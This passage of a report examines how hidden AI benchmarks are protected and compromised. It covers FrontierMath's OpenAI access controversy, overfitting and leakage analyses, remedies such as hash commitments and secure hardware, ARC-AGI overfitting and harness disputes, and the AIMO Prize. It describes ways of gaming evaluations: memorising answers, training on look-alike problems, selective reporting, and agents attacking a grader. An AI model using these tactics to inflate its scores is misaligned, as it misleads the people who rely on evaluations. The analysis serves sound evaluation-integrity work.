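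A failed attack is only limited evidence that a grader is safe. The attacking and repairing agents both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they may have missed the same flaws. A more capable agent might also find a way through. Organisers need to repeat the attacks whenever they change the grader or admit much stronger agents. They can use throwaway problems so that the hidden ones never reach the company whose model runs the attack.

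## FrontierMath: who may see the hidden problems

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so the secrecy of a hidden test depends on the companies that handle it. The best-known example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI paid for the problems and had most of the answers while its models were tested on them.

### How Epoch AI made the test

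*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the test in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped create original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each has an answer that a program can check, such as a very large whole number or a matrix, and reviewers made sure that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing it. None of the six leading models in the first tests solved more than 2% of the problems.

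The test later grew to 350 problems, and Epoch published 12 of them. Tiers 1–3 contain 300 problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 50 research-level problems.

Because the program checks only the final answer, a model that has memorized that answer gets full credit without doing any mathematics. Access to the solutions therefore matters more than it would on a test that grades whole proofs. Keeping a problem secret also doesn't guarantee that its mathematics is new. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved by finding a 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

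### What OpenAI paid for, and who knew

Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the statements and solutions, apart from a subset described below. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

The announcement in November 2024 did not mention OpenAI. Epoch needed the company's permission to name it, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI's marketing for o3 featured a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in the research paper for its "support", but did not disclose that the company had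 access to the problems.

OpenAI's involvement became public in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had made the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. Many did not know that an AI company had access to their work.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that this had been a mistake, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI or revealing its access to the data. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, though, as it later acknowledged, nothing had prevented it from telling all of them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.

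### The criticism and Epoch's reply

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters asked for this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written agreement would help much, since outsiders could not check compliance and developers often train on test data without noticing. Breaking a written promise would at least have carried more legal risk.

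Critics also pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it liked, it could compare many small models and partly trained versions and keep whichever scored well. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* also makes this argument. Selecting models this way would be adaptive overfitting, or something worse, since OpenAI could also read the problems.

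OpenAI staff denied using the data to guide the development of o3. The timing makes this plausible, because OpenAI's score may come from a set of 180 problems dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before o3 was announced, although earlier versions of the set existed. This argument does not apply to later models.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote of the test's "collapse" and quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, admitting that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score. Glazer believed the score was legitimate. "Collapse" seems too strong, since AI companies kept reporting FrontierMath scores, but Romer was right that nobody independent could yet vouch for the result that had made the test famous.

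### Scores on shared and withheld problems

Epoch's remedy was to withhold some material from OpenAI. Besiroglu described this subset as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it, and OpenAI was to receive the problem statements without the solutions. For Tier 4, Epoch later withheld the statements as well. Epoch AI gives the division for the version in use until June 2026:

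| | Unpublished problems | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Epoch calls all 290 problems in the first row "private", but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* warns readers not to confuse private problems with those withheld from OpenAI. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some problems in the current version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

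If an OpenAI model had memorised solutions, it should do better on the shared problems than on the withheld ones. Epoch has reported this comparison for three models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its post on GPT-5.4.

| Model | Tier | Solved, shared with OpenAI | Solved, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
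| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the shared problems. The margin of error is about ±15 points, so the result is consistent with both no inflation and inflation of 20 points. OpenAI could also have worked out the 53 missing solutions from the problem statements, which would make the comparison uninformative.

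On Tier 4, all three models did better on the withheld problems than on the shared ones. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the results don't rule out overfitting. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3 times in 100, so the withheld problems are probably easier. Memorised solutions could then have raised the score on the shared problems without closing the gap.

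Testing models from other companies would provide the missing baseline. If a Claude model that had seen neither group of problems also scored 30 points higher on the withheld ones, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty. If it scored 5% on the shared problems and 55% on the withheld ones, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the shared problems would look suspicious.

OpenAI's access to problems matters less for more recent scores because they are so high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, which has 41 unpublished problems in the current version. If the score covers all 41, the model solved 40 and missed at most one of the problems that OpenAI does not hold. Access to the others can't explain that result.

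### Problems that pass through a company's servers

Even the 20 withheld problems have reached OpenAI's servers. Epoch normally tests a model by sending each problem as readable text to the developer's servers through an API, a connection for outside software. When the API kept timing out, Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, as it had done earlier with the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI. These companies do not receive Epoch's solutions this way, but they do receive their own models' attempts, some of which are correct.

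Nobody outside a company can tell whether it searches its logs for test problems. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* put the odds at at least 2 to 1 against OpenAI doing so, citing privacy rules and the risk of bad publicity or a whistleblower. This is a guess, and the commenter had become less confident in it.

| Remedy | Who could still see the problems | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
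| No-logging agreement | The model's developer, if it breaks the agreement | Outsiders can't check compliance |
| Single use of each problem | The developer, during and after the test | The organiser needs new problems every round |
| Neutral host | The host | Developers must hand over their models |
| Secure hardware | Nobody, unless the chip or program has a flaw | Both sides must trust the chip maker |
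| Computing on encrypted data | Nobody | Far too slow for today's large models |

A no-logging agreement is the cheapest option and works with any model whose developer offers one. The ARC Prize relies on such agreements for its semi-private set.

If problems are used only once, a leak after the test does no harm. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten new problems between 2 and 5 October 2026. Each system had 24 hours and was allowed no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions the following week, and on 14 October First Proof published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs. The short testing period leaves a company little time to exploit the problems it sees, although the ban on human help still depends partly on trust. A larger weakness is that ten problems are too few for a precise comparison. The best system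 solved nine and GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven, a difference that could easily be luck.

A neutral host receives both the model and the problems and runs the test itself, as NIST does in the programme described earlier. Epoch did something similar with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose files anyone can download. To protect the problems, it ran the model on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the model did equally well there on public tests, but so many requests failed that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and accepted a larger margin of error. Developers of closed models would have to trust the host with some of their most valuable files.

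Secure hardware can keep both secrets. It uses a processor that encrypts its working memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it:

1. The developer and the organiser inspect and approve a testing program.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed statement identifying exactly which program is running.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the organiser sends the encrypted problems.
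4. The program decrypts both inside the processor, runs the test and releases only the score.

Purely cryptographic methods avoid the need to trust a chip. With homomorphic encryption, for example, the developer's computers run the model on encrypted problems and return an encrypted answer that only the organiser can read. Each step takes vastly longer than normal, which rules the method out for an agent that may generate hundreds of thousands of words per problem.

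If an agent contest releases only a score, nobody can read the transcripts to look for cheating. The program could send them to the organiser, who already knows the problems, but the transcripts would reveal reasoning that many developers keep secret. The secure processor is also a poor fit for agents that need the live web, because their searches can leak parts of a problem.

### Proving that the problems did not change

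Readers who can't see the problems may also worry that the organiser will swap some after seeing the results. A hash prevents this. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file by a public formula, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a common standard, gives 64 characters for a file of any length. Its designers intended it to be infeasible to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same one. An organiser can use it as follows:

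1. Put each problem and its answer in a file, and add a long random string.
2. Publish the hash of every file before the contest.
3. Publish the files after the contest, including the random strings.
4. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and compare them with the published ones.

Without the random string, someone who knew the problem and the file's format could try every whole number up to a billion as the answer and see which one produced a matching hash.

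Matching hashes prove that the organiser had these exact files when it published the hashes, but not that the answers are right, that no entrant had seen the problems, or that the organiser used these files for scoring. An organiser could prepare several sets, publish hashes for all of them and later reveal only the set that suited a favoured team, so it should commit to a single set and reveal all of it.

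Publishing hashes works best for a test that is used once and then released, because outsiders cannot check the hash of a file that stays secret. A permanent test such as FrontierMath would need an independent auditor to compare the files with the hashes. If each problem had its own hash, outsiders could still count how many problems had changed between versions, but they could not tell whether the changes were improvements.

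### Errors that outsiders could not find

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. In January 2026, Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-graded the stored answers. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch retested every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4.

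That May, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human experts checked the problems, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to the changelog, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, which left 338 in the new version.

The original estimate was too low by a factor of about eight. A reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily make the same mistake as the author, and few reviewers can spend days solving a problem from scratch. For GSM1k, people avoided this by solving each problem without seeing the answer, but that is far easier to do with school arithmetic.

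The errors also distorted what people believed about AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that even repeated runs of all the available models would solve under 70% of the problems. Models had by then solved 57% at least once, and about 58% of the original problems turned out to need no correction. The solved problems need not be the same as the ones that needed no correction, since a model can sometimes reach the expected answer to a faulty problem. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain much of the apparent limit on AI's ability.

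In spring 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old version of Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. Some of the difference comes from a better model, but all models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar.

The similar ranking is also mild evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the answers OpenAI had access to. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have got credit for wrong answers, and its score would have fallen relative to its rivals' once Epoch corrected the key. Epoch could test this directly by checking how often each model gave the old, wrong answers to the shared problems.

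Apart from Epoch, only OpenAI could have audited most of the test, and it had less reason to look for errors than a rival with a lower score. An organiser can reduce the risk of missed errors by paying mathematicians with no ties to the sponsor to solve a sample of problems without seeing the answers. It can also investigate whenever models from several companies agree on an answer that differs from the answer key.

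Epoch AI's newer tests use problems that were unsolved when the tests began, so a sponsor could not hold the answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. For another set, described in *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program checks each proposed solution and a mathematician then confirms it. Later models may still learn the solutions to either set once someone publishes them.

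## The ARC Prize: from hidden puzzles to hidden games

A hidden problem can lose its value even if nobody leaks it, because a model may have practised on thousands of similar problems. The ARC Prize, an annual contest in abstract reasoning, had this trouble with its puzzles. In 2026 it added a test made of small video games and designed the hidden games to differ from the published ones. The best AI models' scores on hidden games still rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months.

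### From 20% to 91%

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, not language or general knowledge. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from private puzzles, so memorising the public ones should not help much.

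The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers the contests up to 2025, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results of 4 December 2026.

| Year | Test | Teams | Best private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 (both 2026 contests) | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | included above | 72.56% |

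The 2020 winner used brute force to search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The 2024 gains came from test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its model on the examples in each new puzzle before answering.

The best score fell in 2025 because the puzzles became harder. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle may require several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The winning team, NVARC from the chip maker Nvidia, trained a small model on generated puzzles and added test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the team's computing cost was $0.20 per puzzle. The runner-up scored 16.5%, according to ARC Prize (2025).

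In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest under the team name Fields Model, and four teams passed the long-standing target of 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had promised the grand prize to the top-scoring team even if nobody reached the target, because this was the last year of the puzzle contest. Tufa Labs came second in the puzzle contest and won the game contest.

Kaggle runs every entry offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a limit of four graphics cards and twelve hours for the puzzles. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters within these limits, Frieder removed some of its components and stored many of the others as three-bit numbers. ARC Prize tests closed commercial models separately, on the semi-private problems, and lists their results on its own leaderboard.

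### How look-alike puzzles can cover a hidden set

Nobody had to see a private puzzle to prepare for it, because the private puzzles resembled the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 also had about ten public puzzles for every private one, so there was plenty of material to imitate. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could exploit this:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have a model solve them.
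3. Use a program to check the solutions, and keep the correct ones.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to those solutions, then start again.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles. If each puzzle combined two of 200 basic rules, there would be 19,900 possible pairs, and a million random puzzles would include each pair about 50 times. With three rules per puzzle, there would be 1.3 million combinations, and a million puzzles would include about half of them. With four, they would include less than 2%. Harder puzzles therefore delay this strategy but don't prevent it, especially because a model can also learn from near matches.

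ARC Prize counts this as overfitting, though nobody has leaked or memorised a test problem. Chollet designed the test to measure how well a system copes with something new, and very little in it is new to a model that has trained on a million similar puzzles. Such a model can solve grid puzzles, and that seems to be a real skill, like the one people gain by practising. But its score is a poor guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar task of another kind.

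Comparing public and private scores would not reveal the problem, because training on look-alike puzzles would raise both equally. The comparison was also unreliable for ARC-AGI-1. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize acknowledged anecdotal evidence that its public, semi-private and private sets were not equally hard for people.

### How strong is the evidence?

ARC Prize believes that developers of leading models have trained on look-alikes of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either on purpose or incidentally. Its main evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize tests models by sending each grid as rows of digits, and its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet Gemini wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those digits stand for in the version people see.

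This is good evidence that Gemini had learned the colour code and recognised the format. Even a model that knew the ten colours but not their order would match two given digits correctly by guessing only once in 90 tries. The evidence that Gemini was trained on look-alikes is much weaker, because the colour code is public and Gemini could have learned it from research papers, discussions and the public puzzles. It is also impossible to tell from a single quotation how often this happened or how many points it added. With SWE-bench Verified, too, evidence of exposure did not show that exposure raised scores.

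A more informative test would change the format but keep the rules, for instance by replacing the digits with random letters. If a model's score fell sharply, the model had probably relied on practice with the usual format. Part of the drop might occur because the letters are harder to read, so the testers would need to compare models that had practised with the usual format and models that had not.

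The contest is better evidence that look-alikes help, because NVARC openly trained on generated puzzles and won. Its score was only 24%, however, so a small model needed much more than look-alikes to do well. ARC Prize's suspicion about the commercial models is plausible but unproven. Their developers had the means and the motive, and high scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over at first to the new games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, though some of that gap had nothing to do with practice.

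### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, depending on the game. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. It might discover that one key moves a shape, that the shape can push certain blocks, and that a level ends when the blocks match a pattern elsewhere on the screen. Later levels combine the rules the agent learned in earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter.

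There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. Hidden games now outnumber public ones by more than four to one. More importantly, the hidden games are out-of-distribution. They use a wider range of mechanics, with limited overlap with the public games, so even a million variations on the public games would miss much of what the hidden ones require.

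The hidden games are also considerably harder for both people and AI, which makes the scores harder to interpret. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The drop could reflect unfamiliar mechanics, greater difficulty or both. Hidden games of a different kind that were as hard for people as the public ones would have separated these two effects.

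**Testing for novelty.** The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the collection. To check the second requirement, they compared the lengths of programs that solve the games. Let *L*(*A*) and *L*(*B*) be the lengths of separate solutions to games *A* and *B*, and *L*(*A*, *B*) the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

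*L*(*A*, *B*) ≤ ½ [*L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*)].

The idea is that similar games share most of their solution, so one program that solves both needs much less code than two separate programs. Two games with 400-line solutions would fail the test if a single program of 400 lines or fewer could solve both.

This threshold is lenient. Suppose the two solutions have 300 lines in common. A joint program would need those 300 lines and another 100 for each game, or 500, so the games would pass despite sharing three-quarters of their code. If every program were as short as possible, a joint program could never be shorter than either solution. Two games could then fail only if their solutions were equally long and one program of that length solved both. Real programs contain some unnecessary code, so the test may catch more than exact duplicates, but it can't guarantee much variety. It also doesn't compare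 the games with any that an AI company might generate for training.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The 486 testers tried 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. When many players got stuck at the same point, the designers watched recordings to find out whether the level was unclear. Software also made random moves in the games to make sure that luck would rarely be enough.

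These checks rule out games that demand something unguessable, since two strangers could not have finished one. The same fault made some SWE-bench Verified problems nearly impossible. But ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that a few people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### Scoring by the number of moves

An agent could eventually win many games by trying everything. The two best entries in a trial contest in summer 2025, which had three public and three hidden games, worked roughly this way. The winner, from Tufa Labs, used a small network to predict which moves would change the screen, and scored 12.58%.

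ARC-AGI-3 therefore rewards agents for using few moves. If a good first-time human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap on how far it can gain by beating the human. When the human needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 1%. An agent that needs 20 scores 25%. The human figure comes from the better half of the players who finished the level, though not from the very best. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. The total is the average over all games.

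In tests of commercial models, ARC Prize limits the cost by stopping the agent after about five times as many actions as a human takes. The agent in the first example would run out of actions after 50 and score zero.

This rule makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finished every level of every game but took four times as many actions as the human would score only about 6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from recordings of play that even the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

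### Which harness should count?

ARC Prize originally planned to allow no harness on its official leaderboard. Every model received the same prompt, a few sentences explaining that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its reply would be carried to the next turn. It had no tools. ARC Prize reasoned that a general intelligence should cope with a new task without special preparation, as people do when they walk into the testing centre. If a harness contained strategies for the games, a model's score would partly measure the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness.

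ARC Prize also refused to report scores on public games there. To show how little such scores meant, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Builders of custom harnesses could post their results on a separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where scores for the games are self-reported and ARC Prize does not normally check them.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this policy with an experiment. ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write short programs to search the record of its past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

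The harness apparently carried over to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, but it failed on another new game. The result therefore doesn't quite support ARC Prize's view that it is clear evidence that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The unpredictability of harness scores is a fair reason for caution, but the experiment also showed that Opus 4.6 could play at least one game almost as efficiently as people once it had a usable record of its actions.

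Results from other harnesses soon made the official scores look odd. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened on screen and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures are somewhat generous, because whenever a game's score fell below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. They disclosed this, but it is still a mild form of selective reporting, and the games were open for anyone to study.

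**OpenAI's objection.** On 29 July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official procedure was itself a harness, and a bad one for its models. Its criticism concerned two features:

- After every move, the procedure discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
- When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the procedure deleted the oldest part. In a long game, the model lost its early discoveries.

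OpenAI changed both by keeping the reasoning between moves and replacing deletion with compaction, which condenses the model's history into a summary when it grows too long. OpenAI ordinarily uses these settings in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI tested its own model, and only on public games, but the comparison is persuasive because neither setting contains any information about ARC-AGI-3. The accompanying claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is less persuasive. It compares the 38.3% with the official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which came from the harder, hidden games, so the two numbers don't show which model was better.

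In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark remained unacceptable, but that general settings any customer can use were fine. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two kinds of result now on the official leaderboard, one for each harness. The Standard harness passes on only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

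Those two scores come from different settings for how long the model thinks. ARC Prize also gives results at matching settings, with the cost of each test:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

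Extra thinking helps a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct it, and does so more reliably with more effort. The Provider Adapter also costs less at every effort level, so its higher scores did not come from spending more money.

The choice of harness can even change which model ranks first. The table below lists semi-private game scores from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize and Faisal.

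| Model | Tested in 2026 | Original or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but the other recent scores on the list match those from Provider Adapter runs. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by 2 with the Provider Adapter.

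OpenAI seems to have had the stronger argument. Deleting a model's reasoning after each move is as much a design decision as keeping it, and a user of the model would normally keep it. ARC Prize's worry about special preparation still applies to a harness built around the games, and to some extent to the Provider Adapter, because outsiders can't see what a company's system does behind its API. Publishing both scores is sensible because the Standard score measures how well a model manages using its own notes, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get.

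The contest takes a third approach and lets entrants build any harness they like. To guard against special preparation, it tests each harness on 55 private games the builder has never seen. One idea from the earlier dispute did well there. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, lead author of the Duke harness, and colleagues won first place for papers by giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

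### Public and private scores in the 2026 contest

Frieder's best entries scored 87.22% on Kaggle's public leaderboard for the puzzles, which also uses hidden problems, and 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the games. The best private scores were Chen's 91.25% on the puzzles and Tufa Labs' 72.56% on the games. Comparing the best public and private scores doesn't reveal overfitting, because they may belong to different entries. Overfitting would show up only as a drop between one entry's public and private scores.

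The private scores alone show that the winning agents did not succeed only by tuning to the public leaderboard. Teams submitted 98,208 entries across the two contests, so they had many chances to tune their agents this way. But an agent that relied only on this tuning could not have scored 91% on problems that never provided feedback.

Small differences between the top scores are less informative, particularly on the games. If the ranking used all 55 private games, a score near 73% would have a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, because a few games can change the average a lot. A different set of 55 games might well have produced a different winner.

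The 25 public games were a poor guide to scores on either leaderboard. One winner of an interim prize in June told ARC Prize that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. A deliberately different hidden set should work this way, since tuning an agent to the public games then helps little. But it also leaves entrants with less to practise on and probably makes them rely more on the public leaderboard for feedback, which brings back some risk of adaptive overfitting.

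### What the rapid rise says about the design

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5% on its semi-private games. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* listed scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By 2 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. Such a large jump raises the suspicion that something was wrong with the test.

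This is partly due to the scoring rule, which makes steady improvement look sudden by squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that went from using five times as many actions as a human to using the same number would raise its score from 4% to 100% without finishing any more levels. Early models did worse than that and failed most levels outright.

The change of harness explains another part of the rise in scores, but it can't explain most of it, because scores also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% without the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness looks very similar to the original arrangement, in which the model could pass only its reply to its next turn.

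Leakage is harder to rule out. Every test of a commercial model sends the semi-private games through the developer's servers, with the risks described for FrontierMath. By September, several companies had received them. The private games have stayed offline, and Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on them using a model that ran on a small computer, so high scores on unseen games are possible without leaks. But Tufa Labs built its system for this contest, and its result doesn't show how a commercial model would do on the same 55 games. A neutral host could find out by running a commercial model on them offline, if its developer agreed.

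Training on look-alike games is a more serious possibility. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones, but a company could hire designers, or use its models, to produce thousands of games with much more variety than the public set. It could work from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which sets out the screen size, controls and design principles, and from the game software ARC Prize has released. ARC Prize's argument about ARC-AGI-2 would then apply again. "Out-of-distribution" describes how far the hidden games are from the published examples, but a developer's private training data can include games much closer to the hidden ones without anyone outside knowing.

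There are also signs of a real gain in ability. According to Faisal, ARC Prize links the results to the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, and thinks both depend on planning, memory and exploration. This is suggestive, although proving theorems is quite unlike learning a game from scratch. Differences between models are more direct evidence that the games measure something the puzzles don't. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, which ARC Prize's list doesn't specify, or from Anthropic having trained on similar games. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 was worth building, because it clearly separates two models that ARC-AGI-2 barely distinguishes.

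Most likely, models improved greatly at this kind of task, better memory allowed that improvement to show in their scores, and an unknown amount of targeted practice helped. The design protected the test from memorised answers and from simple imitation of the public games. But hiding problems doesn't keep them difficult, so the design could not make the test last. Three companies' models have Provider Adapter scores above 97%, so those scores are no longer much help in judging which is best. Scores in the contest have more room to rise, since its entrants work with far less computing power, and the $700,000 grand prize for the games remains unclaimed.

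ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. If today's best models score near zero on it, that would be only weak evidence that they had overfitted to ARC-AGI-3, because designers naturally choose tasks that current models fail. A fairer check would be for an independent studio to make new games like those in ARC-AGI-3, match them to the old ones for human difficulty and test the same models again. Scale AI took this approach to school maths with GSM1k.

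## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and the AI Cyber Challenge: problems made for the contest

An organiser that needs unseen problems can pay experts to write them. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize commissions new maths questions for each round. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, specialists hid new flaws in real software. No model could have trained on these exact problems. But a new maths question may need only a familiar trick, and a planted flaw may be easier to find or repair than an accidental one.

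### Three rounds of the AIMO Prize

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the $10 million prize in November 2023 to encourage AI models that can reason mathematically. Kaggle hosts the main rounds and runs the entries offline. An international team of mathematicians wrote the questions, according to Sculley and colleagues, who think this made a leak highly unlikely. Sculley sits on the prize's advisory committee.

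The questions are plain text without diagrams, and every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it instantly. In the third round the answers could be anything from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess would almost never succeed. If the natural answer isn't a whole number, the writers convert it. In one second-round question, the answer is a length *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and the agent submits *m* + *n*.

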